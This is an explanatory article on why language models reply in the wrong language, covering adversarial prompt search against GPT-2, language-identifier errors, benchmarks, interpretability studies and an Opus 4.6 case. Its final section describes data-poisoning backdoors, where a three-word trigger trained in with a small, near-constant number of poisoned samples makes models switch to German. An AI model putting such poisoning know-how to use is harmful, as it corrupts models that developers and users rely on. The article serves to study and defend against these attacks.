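Some pairs are more plausible as changes of language because the prompt contains no obvious English word. "Faireune" is "faire une" ("to make a") without the space, and GPT-2 continues it with "to the people". "Jeestune" joins the French words for "I", "is" and "a", and GPT-2 continues it with "and the other". Still, both prompts are fragments that no French speaker would type.

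A few other completions mention the language of the prompt. "Ville duée" leads to "of the French", and "hat Bildhat" to "is a German". Perhaps GPT-2 detects that the fragment is foreign and continues as an English page about France or Germany would. That would fit its training data, in which the surviving French was mostly quotations in English pages.

The scorer also failed on completions. "Burg und" leads to "Wasser" (German for "water"), and "SPD Bei dem" leads to "Tage" ("days"). The German list also includes "Bei von Bei von" as both prompt and completion. The same tokens can't average above 0.5 for both German and English, since a token's two probabilities add up to at most 1. Either the tokens differ invisibly, such as by a leading space, or the list includes pairs that failed the test. The share of bad pairs on the list is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share among ARCA's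 successes.

### Why the search favors ambiguous words

Part of the pattern arises because GPT-2's vocabulary is mostly English, so a token that looks French is often also an English word or part of one.

The objective rewards prompt tokens that fastText classifies as French, and it also rewards English completions that are probable under GPT-2. Since English text is most probable after other English text, the ideal prompt token is one that fastText classifies as French but GPT-2 treats as English, such as "tenant" or "pour".

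Even a fairly accurate scorer can produce mostly false finds when the real behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 1% of the prompts a scorer calls French are in effect English, and that GPT-2 continues all of those in English but only one in a thousand of the genuinely French ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, that gives 1,000 false finds and 99 real ones, so about 91% of the apparent language switches are errors. An optimiser can have an even higher share of errors, because it moves towards whatever scores well instead of sampling at random.

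Language identifiers fail in a similar way when people use them to collect text in rare languages from the web. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Caswell and colleagues in which an identifier had a median F1 score of 98% on benchmark data. F1 combines precision, the share of texts given a label for which that label is correct, with recall, the share of texts in a language that the identifier finds. When people checked the text this identifier had collected from real web pages, the median precision was only 5%.

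Jones and colleagues scored toxicity one token at a time because their search had fooled classifiers that scored whole texts. A token table is harder to fool in one respect, because each token's score is fixed and no odd combination of tokens can raise it. The number of possible mistakes is also limited, so someone could check the highest-scoring "French" tokens by hand and delete the ones that are also English.

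However, the table ignores context, which probably matters more for identifying language than for detecting toxicity. Many insults are recognisable on their own, but "chef" could be French or English, and only the surrounding words can show which.

### Errors on text that people actually write

Some short texts have no single correct label. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) gives the example of the one-word message "No", which could be English, Spanish or Italian. More training data would not help, because the correct label depends on the conversation.

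Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem when they built *CommonLID*, a test set of web text in 109 languages with labels from native speakers. They discarded every line shorter than ten characters because identifying its language was not a meaningful task. The five words that dominate the French prompts each have fewer than ten letters.

Slightly longer strings can be much easier to identify. *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017) reports that a classifier put 15-character strings in the right language family 99.2% of the time and in the exact language 93.0%. "Lieu latitude faire" has 19 characters, so fastText might have been more accurate if it had scored whole prompts, although the result would still have depended on words that also appear in English.

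Informal writing causes errors even for well-supported languages. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found that the 176-language fastText model, tested on the languages it covers, had an F1 of 93.3 on professionally translated sentences but 71.1 on tweets. GlotLID, a newer fastText-type model with about ten times as many languages, fell from 95.7 to 71.8. Names can also mislead GlotLID. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that it labelled a French line about Calvin Klein magazines as Northern Sotho, a South African language.

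Mixed text is harder still. Ojo and colleagues tested several identifiers on sentences that combine two languages, checking whether the two most probable labels were the right pair. The best result was 16%, on Basque and Spanish. On English and German no model got above 6.3%, and on several other pairs most scored zero or close to it. The models often found one of the two languages, usually the dominant one. Ojo and colleagues give no figures for the 176-language model on this test. A search that relied on such an identifier could easily label a half-English prompt as French.

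Romanised text, meaning text in Latin letters from a language that often uses another script, is also hard to identify. Serbian is a mild case, since its speakers commonly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. An earlier version of OpenLID, another fastText-type model, covered only the Cyrillic form. Fedorova and colleagues report that half of the "Bosnian" text in a large web collection that used this version was Serbian in Latin letters. Their new version has a category for Latin-script Serbian, but it identified only 31% of such text among Twitter users and 54% in parliamentary speeches. Informal romanised Hindi or Arabic, which has no fixed spelling, may well be harder.

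Serbian is hard to identify largely because it is so close to Bosnian and Croatian. Fedorova and colleagues found that shared vocabulary often outweighed a spelling difference that any local reader would notice. Sometimes the text is ambiguous. When a native speaker rechecked a set of sentences in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, 40% were also valid in Bokmål, the other form.

Language identifiers can fail outright on low-resource languages. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the 176-language fastText model recognised 3 of 40 Somali texts. GlotLID missed 11 of the 40, labelling them as unrelated African languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. The sample is tiny, but an audit checking for Somali replies would need a tool other than fastText. An identifier may also mislabel a language it doesn't support as a related one that it does, which *FineWeb2* (2025) calls an "out-of-model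 cousin" error.

### Newer identifiers

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared eight identifiers, four of which appear below. The fastText model here is a later version from Meta's translation project, not the one ARCA used.

| Identifier | Languages | F1, clean sentences | F1, web lines | F1, 76 shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 1,868 | 96.5 | 68.6 | 91.6 |
| CLD2 | 158 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
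| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 78.5 |
| fastText (Meta) | 218 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |

The first two F1 columns score each model on the languages it supports, so only the last column compares the models on the same languages. That column combines all the test sets, and GlotLID's lead there may be partly due to overlap with its training data. All four models did worse on web lines than on clean sentences, and CLD2, a 2013 model from Google, had the smallest drop.

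As of 2025, these small classifiers could still outperform large language models. On a smaller sample of the same data, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 had an F1 score of 91.8 on the 76 shared languages, compared with 93.5 for GlotLID. The gap was much wider on African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6. More recent language models may have narrowed the gap.

OpenLID-v3, the 2026 successor to OpenLID-v2, has a "not a language" category for text such as code and broken text. This could be very useful for an ARCA-style search, since many of its prompts barely qualify as language. But Fedorova and colleagues found that the model also tends to put genuine speech in this category when it is rambling and ungrammatical, so a search that used the category to filter out prompts would lose some real text.

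Meister and colleagues propose a different method, UniLID, which is closer to ARCA's token table. It learns how often each token occurs in each language, and then finds the language under which the whole text is most probable. If all languages are equally common to begin with, the probability of French is

$$p(\text{fr} \mid x) = \frac{\prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{fr})}{\sum_{\ell} \prod_i p(x_i \mid \ell)}$$

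(UniLID also chooses the best way to split the text into tokens for each language, which the formula leaves out.)

This rule handles the invented prompts above more sensibly than an average does. If English is the only alternative to French, the prompt with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a product of 0.288 for French and 0.012 for English, so it is 96% likely to be French. With 0.01 in place of 0.4, the probability of French drops to 27%, and the prompt fails instead of passing.

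UniLID also did better than fastText on short, informal text after both were trained on Wikipedia, with an F1 of 0.42 against 0.16, though 0.42 is still low. Because UniLID treats tokens as independent, it would still mistake an English prompt made entirely of words like "tenant" for French if its table rated those words as more French than English.

### What a sounder objective would need

A better search would score the whole prompt and the whole completion. ARCA could still use its token table to rank the vocabulary first, then run an identifier on the full text only for the 32 best candidates at each update. For three-token prompts and completions, a complete run would need 9,600 of these scores. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured about 10,900 sentences a second for Meta's fastText model on a laptop chip, so the extra scoring would take about a second.

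Whole-text scoring with fastText would still ignore word order, so the objective also needs a term for fluency. GPT-2 is a poor judge of French, but a separate French model could supply the term. Comparing it with an English model would deal with shared words more directly:

$$\phi(x, o) = \log P_{\text{fr}}(x) + \log P_{\text{en}}(o) + \alpha \left[ \log q_{\text{fr}}(x) - \log q_{\text{en}}(x) \right]$$

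$P$ is the identifier's probability for the whole text, $q_{\text{fr}}$ and $q_{\text{en}}$ are the probabilities that the French and English models assign to the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the comparison. A prompt that is about as plausible in English as in French gains little from the last term. Gibberish could still score well if the English model assigned it an even lower probability than the French model did, so the search should also require a minimum $q_{\text{fr}}$. Nobody seems to have tried this objective, and an optimiser might exploit it in new ways.

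A second identifier should be kept out of the objective and used only to check the results afterwards, so that the search cannot adapt to it. In tests by Fedorova and colleagues on three regional languages of Italy, requiring OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID to agree raised precision to 98.5%, from 96.5% and 97.6% for the models alone, but lowered recall from about 75% to 69%. In their test on Twitter users who write in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two models never agreed. Lost recall matters less in an audit, where convincing examples are more important than a complete set. CLD2 might be a better check on a fastText-type model than another fastText-type model, because it works differently and may make different mistakes.

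As a last step, French speakers could read each prompt without its completion and say which language they would continue it in. For prompts that include a word like "chef", researchers could also replace it with a word that exists only in French, such as "cuisinier" ("cook"), and see whether GPT-2 still continues in English.

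## Models that change language without being attacked

Translation software produced text in the wrong language before chat models did. A multilingual translation system receives a tag naming the target language, but in an example from *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), the tag specified German and the output was English. The off-target ratio is the share of translations that are in the wrong language. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022), the error is common in zero-shot translation, where the training data contains no translations between the two languages.

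*Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) examined six language pairs in which English was never the target. Nearly all the wrong-language outputs were in English or the source language, and only 1.1% of cases were in any other language. The training data is a likely reason. The system that failed to write German was trained to translate between English and ten other languages, so every non-English sentence it saw in training was paired with an English translation.

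### The Language Confusion Benchmark

A chat model usually gets no language tag and has to work out from the prompt which language to reply in. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure how often models get this wrong. Its monolingual part has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, and the reply should be in the language of the prompt. Its cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages.

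fastText checks each line of a reply, and a separate test looks for stray words. Let $R$ be the set of all replies, $E_L$ those with at least one line in a wrong language, and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong word. The line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The word-level rate (WPR) covers only replies that passed the line test, so a model that usually answers in the wrong language can still score high. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its WPR is 100%. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which would be about 2% for this model.

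| Model | LPR, monolingual | LPR, cross-lingual | WPR, monolingual, non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
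| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 |

Meta's Llama 3 answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, and only 31% of the German prompts entirely in German, even though German is widely used. Llama 3.1, released a few months later, almost eliminated the problem in the monolingual part of the benchmark. One of Cohere's Command models has the best cross-lingual score, but the benchmark is public and anyone can rerun it.

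Cross-lingual failures were much more common on complicated requests. GPT-4o passed about 97% of the time on two sets of simpler prompts and 82% on a set of complex ones. The complex prompts were also far longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they grouped prompts by length. They therefore attribute the difference to complexity.

### Temperature, instruction tuning and examples

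Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature $T$, the model's probability $p(v)$ for each token becomes proportional to $p(v)^{1/T}$, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a temperature of zero is greedy decoding. Command R's monolingual WPR was 97.2% at zero, 96.3% at 0.3 and 86.5% at 1. In Japanese, it fell from 96.9% to 74.5% over the same range.

Instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to answer requests, can reduce or increase language confusion. On six languages, Llama 2 passed the line test 98.5% of the time before Meta's instruction tuning and 6.0% after it, while Command R's pass rate rose from 85.9% to 99.6%. To find out why, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the pretrained Command R themselves. English-only instruction data lowered its monolingual LPR from 86.2% to 77.8%, but a mixture that was 90% English raised it to 98.3%. Since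 both versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that the language of the tuning data causes the difference.

Worked examples in the prompt also had mixed effects. The pretrained Command R almost never obeyed an instruction to write in another language (1.1%), partly because it tended to translate instructions instead of following them. One example raised the rate to 90.7%, and five raised it to 95.0%. But giving the instruction-tuned Command R one example lowered its monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3%. The example was in a different language from the prompt, so harmless foreign text was enough to disturb the output language.

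### Results for newer models

The scores above are now mostly of historical interest. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), but *Language Confusion Gate*, a paper from Alibaba, does not use it, reporting that some of the benchmark's prompts call for mixed-language replies and that its language detector makes mistakes.

In one test, models translated English sentences into languages with other scripts, such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The test used only sentences whose reference translation has no Latin letters. A translation counts as confused if it contains even one character from the wrong script.

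| Model (2025) | Replies with Chinese or Japanese characters | Replies with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Some of the Latin letters may spell names that a reader would accept, so the true error rates could be lower. The companies have since released stronger models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes. Small open models still have the problem, and *TLPO*, from April 2026, trains four of them, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to avoid it.

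Rates from different papers are rarely comparable. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) calculates three rates for the same set of summaries: by token, by line and by whole reply. A single word in the wrong language affects the token rate but often leaves the other two unchanged.

### The confusion point

Researchers define the "confusion point" in a reply in two ways. Marchisio and colleagues define it as the position of the first wrong-language token the model writes. *Language Confusion Gate* defines it as any position where a wrong-language token is among the candidates for sampling, even if the model does not choose that token.

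Marchisio and colleagues found nine confusion points among 1,500 positions in 15 Chinese replies from Command R. The model sampled from the nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (here 0.75). The nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average at the confusion points, against 1.61 elsewhere. In one case the English word "called" was the third most likely token but still had a 22% chance. So confusion points tended to occur where the next word was less certain, but nine cases are very few and show only a correlation.

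Greedy decoding can't cure all of these slips, because the wrong-language token was already the most probable one at 56.74% of Qwen3-8B's confusion points. Suppose there are two candidates, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.6. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks it 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 69\%$$

and greedy decoding picks it every time. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.4 instead, the same changes reduce the error from 40% to 31% and then to zero. A lower temperature thus removes errors at some confusion points and makes them certain at others. In the translation test, greedy decoding reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

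### Masking the wrong tokens

The more encouraging figure is that a right-language token was among Qwen3-8B's top three at 99.29% of confusion points. If $A$ is the set of tokens in permitted languages, a decoder can set the probability of everything else to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A$$

A usable token will almost always remain. Choosing $A$ is difficult because an Arabic sentence about programming may need the word "Python", which a ban on all Latin letters would exclude.

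The Language Confusion Gate is a small neural network that predicts, at every step, which of four groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, or everything else. Its input is the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates the next token's probabilities. The decoder then masks tokens from the groups the gate rules out, but it never masks symbols, the "everything else" group, or the script of the preceding word.

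Nobody had to label the training data, because the gate learns from the model's own top candidates after a correction. A token's raw score, or logit, is the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and the token's output embedding $e_i$:

$$h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A token with a long embedding therefore gets a high score even if its direction is only a moderately good match. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% with the longest embeddings, but only 0.14% of tokens in the "everything else" group are. The researchers divide each score by the embedding's length, see which scripts remain near the top, and train the gate to predict those. They don't use the corrected scores to write text, because the bias explains only some errors. English and Chinese both have long embeddings, for example,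 and models still confuse them.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters, before and after | Latin letters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

Translation quality stayed about the same. The gate also barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, whereas retraining the model to prefer consistent replies lowered that accuracy from 61.4% to 57.3%.

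The gate does block some legitimate English, allowing 86.7% of the uses that human annotators had judged natural. On sentences whose reference translation contains Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with any Latin letters fell from 46% to 26%. *Language Confusion Gate* describes this as not much below the 38% in the reference translations, which understates the gap, since 26% is only about two-thirds of 38%. Qwen3-30B also did slightly worse at programming, solving 79.4% of problems on the first try with the gate and 80.6% without it.

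The gate's main limitation for cross-lingual prompt attacks is that it works by script. French and English both use Latin letters, so the gate would do nothing about an English completion to a French prompt.

### English in the middle layers

Why would an English word be a candidate in a Chinese sentence at all? Part of the answer may lie in how models represent meaning. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the hidden state. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $U$ turns the state into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the state $h^{(j)}$ after layer $j$:

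$$P_j = \text{softmax}(U h^{(j)})$$

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied this lens to Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur". The model correctly wrote the Chinese word for "flower". In the first half of the layers, the lens showed neither the Chinese word nor "flower". Then "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the final layers.

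Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this explanation to the apparent one, that the model translates into English and back. Researchers using the logit lens only observe the hidden states, so they can't show that the English-like stage is necessary for the answer.

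Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, went further and changed the hidden states. They first let four models write freely and checked how often a word's English equivalent showed up inside the model. For Mandarin the share ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. It was highest for nouns and verbs. They then added a "steering vector" $v$ to the hidden state to push a sentence towards a topic such as animals:

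$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. This is causal evidence that English-like representations influence the choice of words in other languages.

In another experiment, Schut and colleagues blended the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. The models mostly still gave the right answer, and only its language changed, with a bias towards English. Apparently, a model's answer can be fixed before its language is. These experiments don't show why a particular reply goes wrong, and the researchers deliberately did not correct language confusion, to avoid altering the models' natural behaviour.

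### The last layers and the neurons in them

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied how this failure arises in Llama-3-8B. They began with replies that changed language, replacing the first token in the wrong language with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written. Replacing this token raised the monolingual LPR from 36.5% to 68.9%, which shows that one token often determines the language of what follows.

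Nie and colleagues then compared good and bad replies layer by layer, using a refined version of the logit lens. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both. Tokens of the right language overtook English in the last few layers only in the good replies. Nie and colleagues call this direct evidence that failed transitions in the last layers cause most of the confusion. But it is a correlation, and partly a trivial one, because English must be ahead by the final layer if the model is about to write an English word. The similarity between good and bad replies before the last few layers is more informative.

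The neuron experiments are stronger evidence. Nie and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the wrong token, and the highest scores were concentrated in the last layers. They then set 100 neurons to zero while the model wrote, choosing them in three different ways:

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Most often important at confusion points | 35.8% |
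| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The second row serves as a control, showing that switching off just any 100 important neurons does not help. The last row shows that the activity of certain neurons helps cause the confusion. Side effects were small, with accuracy falling from 46.4% to 44.9% on a multilingual reasoning test and from 98.4% to 98.2% on sentiment analysis.

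The edit is less impressive as a remedy. Nie and colleagues write that it matches multilingual tuning in most languages, but in their figures it comes within five percentage points in only three of 14 (Portuguese, Chinese and Italian). In Korean, only 40% of lines were in the right language after the edit, compared with 100% after multilingual tuning. The best way of choosing neurons also requires a multilingually tuned version of the model, which could be used instead of the edited one.

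Other interventions can make a model switch languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that switching off 1,000 neurons that move a model's internal representations towards the output language often produced gibberish. Sometimes the model instead gave a coherent answer in another language, such as English for an Italian question. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), switching off the neurons for a dominant language such as English or French made models fall back on another well-resourced language, such as Russian or Arabic. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* adds language vectors to the hidden states instead of switching off neurons, which reduced language confusion across 18 languages and largely preserved task performance.

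### Reasoning in several languages

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are much more likely to mix languages than the answers are. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a study of 18 languages in which general-purpose models kept to the input language more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models did substantially worse, mostly in their intermediate steps.

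Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured the mixing with entropy. If $p_\ell$ is the share of lines in language $\ell$, then

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

which is zero when every line is in the same language. Models mixed most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, probably because training rewards the answer and leaves the steps unconstrained.

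Harder problems seemed to cause more mixing. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Some of this rise may be an artefact, since fastText is unreliable on lines full of formulas. Nine of the ten models had entropies between 0.35 and 0.40 on college mathematics, which is suspiciously uniform for models of such different sizes. But entropy also mostly rose with difficulty on logic puzzles, where formulas are less of a problem.

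Wang and colleagues tested whether the language of reasoning matters by masking all tokens outside a chosen script while models reasoned. When models had to reason about Hindi puzzles in Latin script, their accuracy rose by between 44% and 115%, depending on the model. Hindi's own script gave the worst results, whereas the native script worked best for English, French and Chinese puzzles. Because the experimenters changed only the script, the effect on accuracy is causal. It suggests that mixing languages can help a model that reasons poorly in the user's language.

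The evidence for their explanation of why models mix languages is correlational. The scripts in the hidden layers and those in the written reasoning changed together as puzzles got harder, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.996. But each correlation covers only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly.

Training can make the mixing worse. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, reasoning drifted back to the language that dominated pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek encountered mixing with R1-Zero, a model that it rewarded for correct answers without constraining how it reasoned. R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For its successor, R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes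 reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, added a reward for consistency:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding language consistency during training caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which the developers accepted because people find the result easier to read. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency steadily worsened during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores slightly lower.

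*Language Confusion Gate* and other later papers cite this as evidence of a trade-off between language consistency and reasoning ability, but a slight loss on one coding benchmark is weak evidence for that. The reward also didn't fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues warn that R1 may still reason and even reply in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

### What a searched prompt has to beat

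In the 2024 benchmark, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote at least one line that was not in French for 11.3% of ordinary French prompts. GPT-4o did so for 0.7%, and some of those cases may be language identification errors. These error rates are the baseline for judging a French prompt that was found by search and produced an English completion.

Even a low base rate adds up over many attempts. If a fraction $b$ of ordinary prompts cause a switch, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent attempts is

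$$1 - (1 - b)^n$$

At GPT-4o's 0.7% rate of changing language without being attacked, the chance of at least one change in 200 prompts is about 75%. One success in a search that tried hundreds of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the search helped. A fair test would compare the search's success rate with that of the same number of similar prompts chosen without a search, using the same decoding method. For ARCA's prompts, the comparison set would be random French fragments of three or four tokens rather than well-formed questions.

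The direction of the switch matters too. Most ordinary errors are switches into English, so an English answer to a French prompt is the least surprising kind. On English prompts, all 12 models in the 2024 benchmark had an LPR of at least 98.5%. A Russian answer to an English prompt is much more suspicious, though early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave such answers because of faulty training data.

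An auditor could also adapt the token replacement that Nie and colleagues used. When a French prompt found by search makes the model answer in English, the auditor would replace the first English token with the most probable French one and let the model continue. If the rest is in French, the prompt had probably only changed the choice between two tokens of similar probability. If the model returns to English within a few words, the prompt has a stronger effect on the output language.

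## Training data that teaches a model to change language

Models that change language without being asked to usually switch to English. But early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or one of four other languages, probably because of faulty training data. Anthropic noticed this before it released the model in February 2026. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to change language, which lets them count how many training examples are needed.

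### An English message answered in Russian

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 prints one of the English prompts. The prompt's writer is drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother sleeps in the next room. They feel like dying, but wonder who would take care of her. An early version of the model replied in Russian, which the writer may well have been unable to read.

Signs of Russian appeared inside the model at "next", the sixth word, before it reached "vodka", the seemingly obvious cause. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at any word can reflect only that word and the ones before it. "Vodka" therefore could not have caused these early signs, which appeared when the model had processed only an ordinary English phrase about a sleeping mother.

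One sign came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into simpler components called features, many of which respond to a single concept. A feature for Russia became active at "next". Another came from an activation oracle, a copy of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe hidden states in words. At "next" it produced "the text opens with Russian", and a few words later it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. (The English up to that point is not broken.)

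Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The word "vodka" was evidently not necessary for the switch, but changing one word in one message doesn't show which cue the model relied on.

They also looked at five transcripts, one for each language, and counted how often descriptions of the hidden states mentioned a language by name. In all five, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the model started writing in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

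Such descriptions can be wrong. The activation oracles in the system card seem to be an early form of what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call natural language autoencoders, which use two copies of a model, one to turn a hidden state into text and one to rebuild the hidden state from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, and the descriptions often include invented details, such as phrases that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred from word to word were more likely to be true. The language finding is a recurring theme, so it is more likely to be right, and the Russia feature supports it independently.

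### What the faulty data taught

Signs of Russian appeared before any plausible cue, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

A model could learn from such pairs to guess a prompt's original language. Nothing in the English prompt states that the reply should be in Russian, so the model can only predict a Russian reply by working out from the phrasing or subject that the prompt was originally in Russian. A model that gets good at this will sometimes mistake a native speaker's English for a translation. This fits the early versions of Opus 4.6, which seem to have been guessing the writer's "real" language from very slight evidence.

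Anthropic doesn't report how often the early versions changed language, or describe retraining the model without the faulty pairs, which would be the most direct test of the cause. Still, the researchers predicted a specific and odd fault before they found it, which makes coincidence unlikely. The language switch was therefore probably caused by bad training data, not a gap in safety training.

A developer could catch this fault by comparing the language of each training prompt with the language of its reply. The comparison would wrongly flag translation requests, but the Russian text is visible in the data.

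### A trigger for German

The deliberate experiments use backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers usually choose an exact phrase that nobody would write by accident, but in the Opus 4.6 case the "trigger" was a vague resemblance to translated text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, took Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a point halfway through its pretraining and continued the training with some poisoned samples mixed in. In a poisoned sample, English text turns into German after a three-word trigger. They measured the result in three ways:

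| Metric | Prompts tested | Share of completions that |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | With the trigger | switch to German |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | stay in English |
| Near-trigger accuracy | With a similar but different phrase | stay in English |

Attack success rate, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy are all needed. A model that always writes German has a perfect attack success rate but a clean accuracy of zero. A model that switches language after any strange phrase can do well on both of those metrics but will have poor near-trigger accuracy.

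Souly and colleagues' main finding is that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate was about the same once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, even though a model at 0.1% trains on 50 times as much data per poisoned sample as one at 5%. It also made little difference whether the poisoning came early in pretraining, halfway through or near the end.

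Models learn from data in batches, updating once per batch. When many poisoned samples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data, but they did not test this separately.

The same paper reports a similar result for a different backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish. In models trained from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If this holds at larger scales, a developer can't rely on a huge training set to dilute a small amount of poison.

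Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $\log \log n$ only from about 1.9 to 2.4. They warn that other formulas would also fit the data, so the exact form is uncertain.

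### How the backdoor fades

The German backdoor in Pythia weakened slowly when training continued on clean data alone. In one run, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last. Models that all started with success rates near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, and Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain why.

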